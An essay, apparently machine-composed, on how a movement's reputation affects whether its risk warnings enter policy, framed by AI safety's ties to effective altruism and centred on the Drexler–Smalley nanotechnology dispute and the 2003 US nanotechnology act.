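# How association with a controversial movement affects whether a risk concern is taken up in policy: nanotechnology, other contested sciences and AI safety

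## How can a movement's reputation change the fate of a warning?

Warnings about new technologies often come first from small communities, years before any government or scientific academy takes an interest. Some of these communities are respected, most are obscure, and a few are widely disliked. Sociologists, economists and political scientists have studied how the reputation of a person or group affects the way others receive what they say. Their findings bear on whether a sound warning can fail because of the people known for making it.

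The question matters now for AI safety, the work of preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control over it. Many people identify AI safety with effective altruism and the rationalist community, two overlapping movements with plenty of critics. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name in September 2026. Older cases include nanotechnology, whose first advocates fell out with chemists.

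A risk agenda is a claim that some technology or hazard is dangerous, together with the research and policies that its proponents want in response. Uptake is the adoption of that agenda by people outside the founding community, and it can be measured by counting papers, grants, laws and official programmes. Three audiences control most uptake, and each has something different to lose by taking up a disreputable subject, whether or not the hazard is real. Scientists risk citations, jobs and the good opinion of referees. Funders risk the trust of their donors or of the legislature that pays for them. Lawmakers risk losing votes and allies, and giving opponents an easy line of attack.

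An author's name can change how reviewers judge the same text. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, asked reviewers to judge one finance manuscript and varied only the author shown. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw a Nobel laureate's name, 48% of those who saw no name, and 65% of those who saw a little-known author's name. The summary for the Peer Review Congress counts 534 completed reports, a large sample for a study of this kind. But the experiment tested the effect of fame, and neither author belonged to a movement that the reviewers disliked. Weaker signals of status seem to have much less effect. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, had 4,147 scientists from six disciplines rate abstracts by authors from higher- and lower-status countries and universities,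 and found only weak evidence of bias.

### Boundary work

Scientists have to decide in practice who counts as one of them. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) used the term "boundary work" for their efforts to draw a social boundary between science and some other activity by attributing selected characteristics to science's methods, values and practitioners. Philosophers had long looked for a permanent criterion for separating the two. Gieryn, a sociologist, studied what scientists said in public when they had something to gain or lose, and found that they described science differently depending on their opponent.

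The Victorian physicist John Tyndall wanted public money and university places for science. When arguing against the clergy, he described science as empirical and useful. Engineers could claim the steam engine and the telegraph as their own, so against them he described science as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. Gieryn calls this use of boundary work "expansion" because it seeks authority over a domain that another profession holds.

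Unpopular warnings are more likely to meet what Gieryn called monopolization, in which one group of scientists keeps professional authority and resources for itself by shutting out rivals who also claim to be scientists. His example is phrenology, the doctrine that the bumps on a skull reveal mental faculties, in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. The city's anatomists and their allies complained that George Combe, its chief advocate there, put a quasi-religious mission ahead of knowledge, that the theory was too vague to test, and that Combe appealed to the public over the heads of experts. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Yet physiological psychologists adopted some ideas of Franz Joseph Gall, phrenology's founder, while Combe remained excluded. Scientists can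 accept a movement's ideas without accepting its advocates, so a historian who looks only at which people were admitted will miss part of the uptake.

Scientists also use boundary work to protect their autonomy. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration wanted tighter controls on open research that might help the Soviet military. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied in 1982 that university science produces basic knowledge rather than instructions for building hardware, and that the leaks came from elsewhere. The same motive probably leads scientists to resist warnings about their own field. A warning that a field is dangerous invites outsiders to regulate it, which gives the field's members a reason to say that whoever made it is not a scientist, whatever they think of the argument.

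Gieryn expected the same rhetoric to appear between specialties within science and in other professions, and it has. *Boundary Work among Groups, Occupations and Organizations* (Langley, Lindberg and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 160 studies of it. AI research has an internal boundary of this kind, which shows that a community that is subject to boundary work can also practise it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that researchers often treat work on algorithmic bias, misinformation and the concentration of power as outside AI safety or marginal to it, although this work plainly aims to prevent harm from AI.

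### Stigma and party cues

Stigma by association is the loss of standing that a person or idea suffers because of links to others in disrepute. Unlike boundary work, it can happen without anyone intending it. One of the clearest measurements comes from Hollywood in the early 1950s, when the film industry blacklisted some 300 people as suspected communists. Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao studied artists who were not on the list (summarised in Stanford GSB, 2010). They found that an artist who had worked with a blacklisted person was 13% less likely to find a job, even if the two had worked together before the list existed. The drop was 20% for actors who had worked with a writer later blacklisted. It was 9% for Oscar winners, so prestige gave some protection.

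Scientists behave similarly, though the effects are smaller. Hussinger and Pellens (2019), in *Guilt by association*, studied researchers who had no part in misconduct but had previously collaborated with someone later found to have committed it. Afterwards, other scientists cited these researchers 8–9% less often than they cited a control group. Citations also fell after accusations unrelated to research. According to a blog summary, *The Scientific Community Sanctions Sexual Misconduct*, a study of 210 scientists publicly accused of sexual misconduct found that colleagues cited their earlier papers less once the allegations came out. The accused scientists' closest co-authors cut their citations the most, as one would expect if they wanted to distance themselves.

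Party leaders can also change a warning's fate by signalling to their supporters which side of the issue is theirs. Such a signal is called a party cue. The US Defense Department gave a very plain one in September 2026, when it posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Cues save voters and backbenchers the work of judging a technical question themselves, and they may also affect whom people regard as qualified to judge it. *Below the Surface* (2026), on the resilience of science as a social institution, cites 2011 work by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who found that people regard someone as a genuine expert when that person's conclusions fit the values of their own group. If so, sending more experts to testify will not by itself cancel a hostile cue, because the cue's audience will doubt that they are experts.

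Stigma should lower support for an idea among more or less all groups, whereas a party cue should lower it among one party's supporters and may well raise it among the other's.

### The movements around AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It grew in the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities, with causes such as malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. AI safety later became a major focus for part of the movement, and EA money became important to the field early on. Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. EA's reputation suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and previously a leading representative of the movement, was convicted of fraud. People can also be associated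 with EA without identifying as effective altruists. Scribner notes that *Time* found deep EA ties among the early staff and funders of the AI company Anthropic, although neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

The rationalist community is a network that formed largely around LessWrong, a website that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its members wanted to reason better and often discussed probability and cognitive bias. They were also discussing extinction risk from AI before most AI researchers were. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the origins of AI safety to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

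Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a central moral priority. Longtermists usually argue that the future could hold vastly more people than are alive now, so even a small cut in the chance of extinction would be worth a great deal. Many effective altruists are not longtermists. AI safety does not depend on the view either, since a catastrophe within decades would kill people who are already alive.

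*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that scholars have criticized AI safety's links to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism for making the field ideologically homogeneous and excluding outsiders. This criticism is partly about whether the field's conclusions are reliable, because people who share premises, friends and funders may agree for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

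### When discounting a source is reasonable

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a risk is real, and then a source warns of it. How much they should change their estimate depends on how often the source would warn if the risk were real and how often it would warn if the risk were not real. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic applies generally.

A selective source might warn 90% of the time when a risk is real and 30% of the time when it is not. If 100 out of 1,000 alleged risks like this one are real, the source would warn of 90 of them and of 270 of the other 900. Only 90 of its 360 warnings would then be correct, so a warning should raise credence in the risk from 10% to 25%.

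A committed community might warn 95% of the time when a risk is real and 90% of the time when it is not. It would then warn of 95 real risks and 810 unreal ones. Only 95 of those 905 warnings are correct, so a warning raises the credence only from 10% to about 10.5%. This community misses fewer real dangers than the selective source, but its warnings carry almost no information because it would probably have issued them even if the risks were not real.

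If two selective sources judge independently, both warn in 81 of the 100 cases where the risk is real and in 81 of the 900 where it is not. When both warn, the credence that the risk is real therefore rises to 50%.

| Who warns | Chance of the warning if the risk is real | Chance if it is not | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One selective source | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| A committed community | 95% | 90% | about 10.5% |
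| Two independent selective sources | 81% | 9% | 50% |

By Bayes' rule, the odds after the warning equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two chances. The starting odds are 1 to 9. The selective source multiplies them by 3, the committed community by about 1.06, and the independent pair by 9.

So a lawmaker who discounts a warning because "they always say that" may be reasoning well. But discounting the community should only return the lawmaker's credence to roughly 10%, where it started. To treat the warning as evidence that the risk isn't real, the lawmaker would have to think the community is more likely to warn of false dangers than of true ones, which is implausible for any group. However, if the community had examined the risk and not warned, the lawmaker's credence should have fallen to about 5%.

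It is also fair to ask how the sources are connected, because a second source raises the credence from 25% to 50% only if it is independent, and leaves it at 25% if it merely repeats the first. Ten signatures from people who share an employer, a funder and a set of friends are weaker evidence than ten from strangers, and a former sceptic's signature may be stronger evidence than any of them. The main dispute is usually over the 90% figure. Critics of a movement think it would have issued the warning regardless, while its members think they investigated and found something. Onlookers who dislike the movement can raise their estimate without learning anything new about its record.

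A warning normally comes with reasons, such as a calculation, an experiment or a description of how something would go wrong, and a competent person can check those regardless of who wrote them down. After a proper check, it hardly matters who made the warning. But checking takes time, and people use reputation to decide what to check. For *Automating the Horae* (2016), Reyes-Galindo interviewed volunteer moderators at arXiv, the main repository for physics preprints. They described sorting submissions by quick clues such as familiar names, standard topics and appropriate references, and they read very few papers in full. This does little harm at arXiv, since the moderators reject only about 1% of physics submissions. Relying on reputation becomes a serious problem when a whole subject looks so disreputable that nobody with the skill to check it is willing to be seen doing so. The philosopher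 Huw Price calls this a reputation trap.

### Telling reputation from evidence

Many rejected ideas, including phrenology, deserved to be rejected. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments that appeared to contradict Combe's claims about the cerebellum, and Combe responded by calling phrenology an "estimative" science rather than an exact one. The anatomists had professional reasons to keep Combe out, but they were also right about phrenology. In every case of a rejected warning, showing that critics had a motive does not show that the motive caused the rejection.

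Even with a large dataset, it is hard to separate the effect of a bad reputation from other causes. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, examined more than 1,100 retracted papers and the older articles closest to them in subject. After a retraction, those related articles had a lasting 5–10% drop in citations relative to controls. New papers and funding in the area also declined. Scientists may have avoided the area because they feared being associated with it, or because they learned that it rested on weak foundations. Azoulay and colleagues think their results fit the fear of association, but they say they cannot rule out the other explanation.

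A movement's own conduct can also turn scientists against it. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017), written for Open Philanthropy partly with research on AI risk in mind, examines cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, whose advocates ended up feuding with cryobiologists and chemists. Muehlhauser attributes the feuds partly to advocates courting the public before they had done much technical work and disparaging scientists in neighbouring fields. Scientists who respond to an insult are reacting to behaviour rather than to a label, and a movement can change its behaviour more easily than its name.

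Four tests help to separate the effect of the messenger from the effect of the evidence.

The most direct way to test whether the messenger's reputation mattered is to check whether officials treated a concern differently when the messenger changed but the evidence did not. If they ignored a claim for a decade, then gave it a hearing within months of a respected figure repeating it without new support, the messenger probably mattered. However, the evidence seldom stays the same, and respected figures often speak up because they have seen something new.

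Timing is a second way to check whether reputation caused a loss of support. If it did, the loss should begin after the scandal or public attack. The misconduct allegations are a good test because the papers were already in print and only their authors' standing had changed. Timing is a weaker guide in politics, where several things tend to happen in the same month.

The third is comparison, which means checking whether a similar concern fared differently with different messengers. Azoulay and colleagues' data allow a comparison of this kind. Neighbouring articles lost more citations when a retraction involved fraud than when it followed an honest mistake, although both kinds of retraction remove a finding from the record. The extra loss looks like stigma, though fraud may also give readers reason to doubt related data. Historical cases are even harder to match closely, because no two hazards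 have equally good evidence behind them.

The last test is whether randomized experiments show the effect. An experimenter can keep the text the same and change only the name attached to it, as Huber and colleagues did, so differences in the evidence cannot explain the result. But experiments usually record a single quick judgement by someone with nothing at stake, whereas a senator or programme officer decides over months, among colleagues who will remember the decision. An experimental result is therefore most convincing when a historical case with the right timing, or a good comparison, supports the same conclusion.

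## How were nanotechnology's founders shut out of its public funding?

Nanotechnology is the control of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made the word famous in a 1986 book, where he used it for a technology that did not yet exist and warned that this technology could destroy life on Earth. In 2003 Congress authorized about $3.7 billion for research under that name, but Drexler's circle received no government funding, and Congress dropped a planned study of whether his version of the technology could work.

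### Drexler and the Foresight Institute

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place to bond. He later called this molecular manufacturing, to distinguish it from other research that had come to be called nanotechnology. He expected assemblers to make almost anything without pollution, greatly lengthen life by repairing cells, and open the solar system to settlement.

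A single assembler would be useless because molecules are so small. Bueno's *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology* quotes later calculations by the chemist Richard Smalley, who became Drexler's chief opponent. A machine that placed a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material. But if the machine itself had a billion atoms, it could copy itself in a second. After a minute of doubling, a billion billion machines could together make 50 kilograms a second. The same doubling makes the machines dangerous, because if the copies escaped control and fed on whatever they found, they could consume every living thing and leave what Drexler called "gray goo". Drexler thought the technology was inevitable, so he wanted society to prepare for it and the United States and its allies to research it vigorously.

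*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) traces what happened to the idea between 1986 and 2005. It draws on interviews with 16 participants, 52 issues of the Foresight Institute's newsletter, 262 items from the journal *Science*, 12 congressional hearings and 327 newspaper articles. Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, had founded the institute in 1986 to inform the public about the coming technology. Its members were mostly engineers who were also interested in artificial intelligence, life extension and space. Many of Drexler's associates in his student years belonged to the L5 Society, which promoted space colonies. Science fiction writers took up nanotechnology quickly, and Foresight generally welcomed the publicity. The few scientists who had heard of nanotechnology in the late 1980s thought it was science fiction.

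Drexler had credentials, and lawmakers listened to him well before most chemists did. He received a doctorate in molecular nanotechnology from MIT in 1991, and his technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), won a publishers' award. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment invited him to a workshop on miniaturization, and in 1992 he testified at a hearing chaired by Al Gore, where he presented molecular manufacturing as a solution to industrial pollution.

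### The scientists adopt the word

Scientists found the word "nanotechnology" more useful than the theory behind it. In 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered money for nanotechnology, which it defined as manufacture and measurement between 0.1 and 100 nanometres. Much existing physics, chemistry and materials research fits such a definition without needing an assembler.

Smalley, a professor at Rice University, became the best-known advocate of the broader field. He won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for helping to discover fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. He said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started him in nanotechnology, and he gave keynote talks at Foresight's conferences in 1995 and 1997. In 1998 the National Science Foundation co-sponsored a forum held alongside Foresight's conference. Evidently an eminent chemist or a federal agency could still associate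 with Foresight without much embarrassment.

Washington had its own reasons for interest. A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that the budget for biomedical research was doubling over five years while money for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A nanotechnology programme was one way of getting Congress excited about the physical sciences again. Its promoters borrowed freely from Drexler's promises, and one physicist recalled "a lot of hyping way beyond Drexler" by researchers who wanted the money. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. His speech invoked a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, which Drexler had rescued from neglect and presented as the field's origin. (Some accounts date the Initiative to 2003, the year in which Congress gave it a statute.)

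### Joy's essay

Three months after Clinton's speech, Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and a speaker at some Foresight events, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He argued that nanotechnology and other new technologies threatened to wipe out humanity and that research on them should stop. Joy took the warning about nanotechnology from Drexler, who wanted the research to continue.

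This alarmed researchers who had only just won a federal programme and had recently watched public fear shut genetically modified crops out of Europe. In November 2000 *Science* quoted the Stanford biophysicist Steven Block as saying, "The research community needs to divorce itself from the lunatic fringe." By then Foresight had issued safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology, which scientists largely ignored. The publicity got worse. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) described a murderous swarm of nanomachines. In 2003 Salon's *Nano Inc. vs. Nano Think* reported that companies feared a moratorium like the one the ETC Group, a Canadian environmental organization, was already demanding.

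In its own account, *Is the Revolution Real?*, the Foresight Institute says Smalley attacked molecular manufacturing because Joy's essay had put government funding at risk. The dates only partly support this, because Granqvist and Laurila cite Smalley's written testimony to Congress in 1999, the year before the essay, as an example of scientists dismissing Drexler's vision as a scary fantasy. Joy's essay probably made an existing disagreement more urgent. Smalley could still have had a financial motive in 1999, since he was already asking Congress for a nanotechnology programme.

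### Fingers, enzymes and water

Smalley made two technical objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He argued that a machine steering a chemical reaction would have to control every atom involved, with a separate manipulator for each. The manipulators would also be made of atoms, so they could not all fit into a space about a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that a manipulator's atoms would bond to the atom it was carrying, so it often could not release that atom in the right place.

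Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003, and wrote again when Smalley did not answer. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, then arranged an exchange between them and published it on 1 December 2003 as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). In his letter, Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. He argued that his assemblers had no fingers and needed none, because they would position whole reactive molecules. When two molecules meet in the right position, their atoms stay attached to their neighbours while the bonds rearrange, so nothing has to grip each atom. As examples of precise chemistry without fingers, he pointed to enzymes, the proteins that speed up particular reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins. He also asked Smalley to support an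 independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing.

Smalley apologized for any offence and thanked Drexler for the book that had inspired him. He then extended the finger argument to molecules, which contain more atoms and so would need even more fingers. He made a better point when he asked what liquid assemblers would work in if they worked as enzymes do. Enzymes work in water, he argued, and cannot make anything that is unstable in it, which rules out crystals of silicon, steel, titanium and most of what modern industry uses. Assemblers that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to say what it was.

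Drexler answered by describing a factory that would use computers, conveyors and positioning devices, with no enzymes, living cells or roaming robots. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a solvent until they collide. In his "machine-phase" chemistry, a conveyor would bring two chosen molecules together and keep the wrong ones apart, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site could do the work of a solvent or a catalyst. He referred readers to *Nanosystems* for the supporting analysis.

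Bueno, a philosopher, concludes that Drexler left both halves of Smalley's dilemma unanswered and retreated from chemistry into mechanics. This is a little harsh, because Drexler's remark about fixed chemical groups does address the case without water, though in a single sentence. The two men were also partly arguing about different machines, since Smalley was attacking the self-copying assembler of 1986 and Drexler was defending the desktop factory of 1992. Drexler was partly responsible for this, because his first book had made self-replication look essential.

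In his final letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions an assembler could perform reliably would be "very, very short". He then described a recent talk to about 700 pupils near Houston, whose 30 best essays on nanotechnology he had read. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote, and he called on other chemists to help him undo the damage. The accusation has no bearing on whether an assembler would work, and it covers the people around Drexler as well as Drexler himself.

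Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water. As the Foresight Institute pointed out, two chemists had reported in 1984 that enzymes can work in organic solvents, and some even act on vapours. But this didn't show that a molecular factory could build a laptop. Drexler's allies had published quantum-mechanical calculations for single steps, such as placing a carbon atom on a diamond surface, and nobody had built an assembler. Chris Phoenix, who worked with Drexler, conceded on the website Nanotechnology Now that scientists can point out errors in such a design but that the norms of science don't let them accept unverified results. In 2003 a fair referee could have called molecular manufacturing unproven, but not impossible, and whether it could work was a good question for a study.

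### The House bill and the Act

The House of Representatives had already voted for something very close to the independent review that Drexler was asking for. On 7 May 2003 it passed a nanotechnology bill, H.R. 766, by 405 votes to 19 (debate and text in Congressional Record, 2003, under *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*). Under section 8(b), "Study on Molecular Manufacturing", the National Academy of Sciences was to examine the state of the technology, identify the main barriers and review the relevant research. It was then to develop a consensus, "insofar as possible", on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, the Academy would estimate when it might arrive and recommend a research agenda.

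Drexler's associations do not seem to have been a liability in the House, which named his technology in its May 2003 nanotechnology bill. Representative Brad Sherman told the chamber that he had just spent two days at a Foresight conference, had talked at length with Drexler, and had met people from the Singularity Institute, the AI organization that Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded. The House was less receptive to a more conventional worry, the toxicity of nanoparticles. Representative Chris Bell wanted the bill to name toxicological studies, because early experiments had found scarring in the lungs of rodents exposed to carbon nanotubes. The science committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, objected that this was too specific, and the amendment failed, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) in *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003).

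The Senate's bill had no such study. It set up two research centres instead, according to AIP's *Senate Nanotechnology Bill Heads to the Floor* (2003). Congress then agreed on a single text, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which became Public Law 108-153 on 3 December 2003, two days after the magazine published the exchange of letters. The Act contains the Senate's centres and an altered form of the House's studies.

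| | H.R. 766, as debated in May 2003 | Public Law 108-153, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the feasibility study | Molecular manufacturing | Molecular self-assembly |
| What it must determine | Feasibility of "the manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular scale" | Feasibility of "molecular self-assembly" for that same manufacture |
| Further instructions | Report on the state of the technology, barriers and relevant research; seek a consensus on feasibility; if feasible, give a timetable and research agenda | None |
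| Topics of the safety study | Self-replicating machines, their release into nature, distribution of molecular manufacturing, encryption, defensive technologies, "human brain extenders", artificial intelligence | The same, without molecular manufacturing and with "enhancement of human intelligence" in place of brain extenders |
| Deadline for the safety study | Six years | Part of the first review, due by June 2005 |
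| Money authorized | $2.36 billion for fiscal 2004–2006 | $3.68 billion for fiscal 2005–2008 |

The sums are maximums, and Congress has to approve the actual spending each year. Neither text set aside money for building assemblers. Drexler's side lost the chance of an official verdict and, if it was favourable, a research agenda that agencies could fund.

In self-assembly, molecules or particles arrange themselves into an ordered structure without a machine to place them. Chemists could already achieve this. Salon reported in 2003 that IBM had made a material from two kinds of nanoparticle that formed a three-dimensional lattice unaided. Congress had therefore replaced an open question with one whose answer was largely known. The central phrase of the House clause survived almost word for word, with "molecular self-assembly" inserted in front of it, so someone seems to have edited the clause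 rather than written a new one. The editing left most of the safety study unchanged. Congress still asked for advice about self-replicating machines escaping into nature, but no longer asked whether Drexler's route to such machines was possible.

Tim Harper and Paul Holister of the consultancy Cientifica thought the new wording was a blunder by someone who didn't understand the subject. But the journalist Howard Lovy argued in *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003), a post on his blog NanoBot, that people who knew the subject well had chosen the words for political reasons. He posted this on 24 November, a week before the magazine published the letters, so the December exchange cannot have caused the change in wording. Smalley's 2001 article and Drexler's open letters came early enough to have influenced it.

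Mark Modzelewski gave the closest thing to an insider's explanation. He had co-founded the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group that strongly backed the bill, and he sat on a nanotechnology panel of the president's science advisers. The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reproduces his answer when the journalist James Pethokoukis asked him about the wording. Modzelewski agreed that everyone already knew self-assembly was possible and said the study could look at "to what extent". He said it might include some aspects of molecular manufacturing, but he doubted it, knowing who was influencing the study. He added that neither legitimate scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

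Foresight replied by asking why, if so, the technology had just been on the cover of *Chemical & Engineering News*. The New Atlantis (2004), a journal of technology and society, objected that politicians who talked about nanotechnology's industrial promise had Drexler's vision in mind and thought they were investing in it. The House vote is evidence against Modzelewski's remark about Congress, since 405 members backed a bill that ordered the study, though few of them are likely to have cared much about that clause. The two texts don't support Pethokoukis's own theory that a shrewd drafter had replaced the word "replication" with "assembly". The House's feasibility clause never mentioned replication, and the Act's safety clause still mentions self-replicating machines.

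Modzelewski's answer shows that he, the industry's spokesman, understood the change and approved of it. This makes it less likely that the change was a simple mistake, but it does not show that he or his group wrote the new wording, and none of these accounts names the person who did. The National Research Council did not publish the study itself until 2006.

### Losing access

The founders' exclusion from the Initiative went well beyond one clause. According to the Foresight Institute, none of the two dozen presentations at the Initiative's 2003 annual conference discussed molecular manufacturing, and none of the billions in government funding went directly to it. Foresight has a stake in the dispute, but Granqvist and Laurila also found that Foresight's community received no government funding. The institute conceded that some of the research the Initiative supported would probably help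 bring about molecular manufacturing.

The futurists also lost access to lawmakers. Peterson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil testified at a House hearing on nanotechnology's effects on society in April 2003, and long-term dangers dominated the discussion. In December the Initiative held a major workshop on the same subject with no futurists present, and none appeared at the later hearings that Granqvist and Laurila studied. Drexler told Salon that many scientists had relabelled their existing work as nanotechnology to get funding, and that others who privately saw promise in molecular manufacturing were keeping quiet for fear of looking like dreamers. There is good evidence that scientists relabelled their work, but the claim that others kept quiet is hard to check and rests mainly on Drexler's word.

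### Who drew the boundary?

The quarrel is a clear case of boundary work, done by the magazine as well as the scientists. Kaplan and Radin's *Bounding an emerging technology* (2011) argues that Drexler and Smalley each used the magazine to define the field in his own favour, and that the magazine also used them. The paper calls such publications "para-scientific" media, which depend on close ties to formal science but also address other kinds of expert. It argues that these outlets turned a complicated set of uncertainties into two irreconcilable positions, which attracted readers and influenced policy and research agendas. The format of the exchange supports this view. Each man wrote two letters, and neither had a reason to say that positioning molecules might work for some reactions and that nobody yet knew how many. A lawmaker who read the exchange would have thought the choice was between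 a Nobel laureate and a visionary.

Granqvist and Laurila find that the popular movement first made government and the public receptive to nanotechnology, through books, lectures and science fiction, and that scientists then used this enthusiasm to win a programme from which they excluded the movement. Edinburgh's phrenologists had been treated in much the same way. The movement did come first, but it is harder to show that the Initiative depended on it. Physicists and chemists wanted more money anyway, and Granqvist and Laurila's evidence for the early years comes largely from Foresight's own newsletter.

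They also found that the scientists' boundary work succeeded with agencies but largely failed with the public, who went on associating nanotechnology with tiny self-copying robots. Scientists had contributed to this by using language much like Drexler's to promise a revolution. Foresight's leaders gave way and decided to talk less about self-replication, and in 2005 they relaunched the institute with the mission of ensuring "the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology".

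### Evidence about motive

Smalley was open about part of his motive. Baum reported that Smalley's objections went beyond science, because he believed that speculation about dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. In the open letter, Drexler quoted him as saying that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from the field and that the Initiative should go ahead. Smalley also had money at stake, because he had co-founded a company in 2000 to make carbon nanotubes. These facts are on record, but the claim that they led to his chemical objections is an inference. Lovy drew a similar inference in NanoBot's *clash of nanotech titans* (2003), where he questioned the motives of Smalley's side but admitted that he could not judge the science.

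Technical doubts about assemblers predate the federal programme. Garfinkel (1990), a journalist with a chemistry degree from MIT, published a critique of Drexler's engineering ten years before the Initiative, when there was no such programme to protect. Muehlhauser argues that the advocates had also antagonised chemists by the way they behaved. Molecular manufacturing might therefore well have gone without federal research money even if Joy had never written his essay or Crichton his novel.

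The rewritten clause is harder to explain by scientific doubt alone. Doubt is a good reason not to pay for building an assembler, but a weak reason to cancel a cheap study meant to test it. Someone certain of the answer might have thought the study a waste of money, but someone who feared the association would have had a stronger reason to stop it, because a National Academy review would have given Drexler's idea some respectability whatever it concluded. Modzelewski's talk of "sci-fi notions" sounds more like fear of the association, but he was speaking after the event and for a trade group.

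## What became of nanotechnology's risk agenda after the split?

Governments went on studying the dangers of nanotechnology after Drexler's circle had lost its place in the field, but they focused on the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment. Manufacturers were already putting nanoparticles into sunscreens, cosmetics and bandages, and nobody knew much about what the particles did in lungs or rivers. Between 2007 and 2015 the US government put about $800 million into research on questions like these. Molecular manufacturing and its possible misuse, which had worried Drexler's circle, got very little official attention.

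This is a case of narrowing, in which officials adopt the less disputed part of a risk agenda and drop the founders' central concern. It is a slightly odd case, because Drexler had warned in 1986 about machines that copy themselves, while other people raised the concern about toxic dust, and the two dangers had little in common beyond the label "nanotechnology".

### The turn to nanoparticles

The most influential early study came from Britain, where Prince Charles had publicly associated himself with fears of gray goo and campaigners wanted a moratorium. Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, commissioned it in June 2003, according to Hansard (2005), the record of Parliament. The study, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, called for immediate research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles and for rules to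 limit exposure.

Anthony Seaton, a physician in the working group, described how the group reached this focus in the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009), a collection of reflections five years on. The physicists dismissed gray goo by reasoning from first principles. Nobody could assess particles in the body that way, because too little was known about how they interact with cells, so the group reasoned by analogy. Carbon nanotubes are long and thin, like asbestos fibres, and rounder nanoparticles resemble the soot in polluted air. Seaton thought that the mere mention of asbestos persuaded people that the group was not protecting the industry.

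The British government then set aside almost no new money for the research. Seaton and colleagues in Edinburgh went ahead without dedicated funds and confirmed that some nanotubes have asbestos-like properties. The working group had also wanted a ban on releasing free nanoparticles to clean up groundwater until more was known, but by 2009 this was happening at 45 sites worldwide, according to a journal article. Even two of Britain's most respected scientific bodies got only part of what they asked for, so a lack of money is weak evidence of stigma. Seaton himself considered the danger a much lower priority for medical research funding than pandemics and air pollution.

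American agencies spent more on safety research. In May 2003 the House had refused to name toxicology in its nanotechnology bill. But in fiscal 2005, according to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the Environmental Protection Agency redirected its nanotechnology money to research on the toxicity of nanomaterials. From fiscal 2007 the National Nanotechnology Initiative reported spending on environment, health and safety separately. The shares below are calculated from the amounts in the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, updated in December 2015.

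| Fiscal year | Environment, health and safety | Whole Initiative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $48.3 million | $1,424.1 million | 3.4% |
| 2010 | $90.2 million | $1,912.8 million | 4.7% |
| 2012 | $109.9 million | $1,857.3 million | 5.9% |
| 2013 | $115.1 million | $1,550.2 million | 7.4% |
| 2015 (estimate) | $98.9 million | $1,487.8 million | 6.6% |

Safety spending more than doubled between 2007 and 2013. Its share of the nanotechnology budget jumped from 2012 to 2013 largely because the Defense Department cut its nanotechnology research by $256 million, while safety spending rose by only $5 million. Agencies also redrew their budget categories, so the figures before and after 2013 are not strictly comparable.

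The physicist Richard Jones thought that concern about nanoparticles had crowded out discussion of the technology's more far-reaching consequences, as he wrote in the Responsible Nano Forum's collection. He blamed the slow start of toxicity research, which left open the question of whether nanoparticles were toxic and let it dominate public debate for years. If he is right, the risk agenda narrowed partly because issues competed for attention, which would have happened however people felt about Drexler.

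### Drexler drops the gray goo
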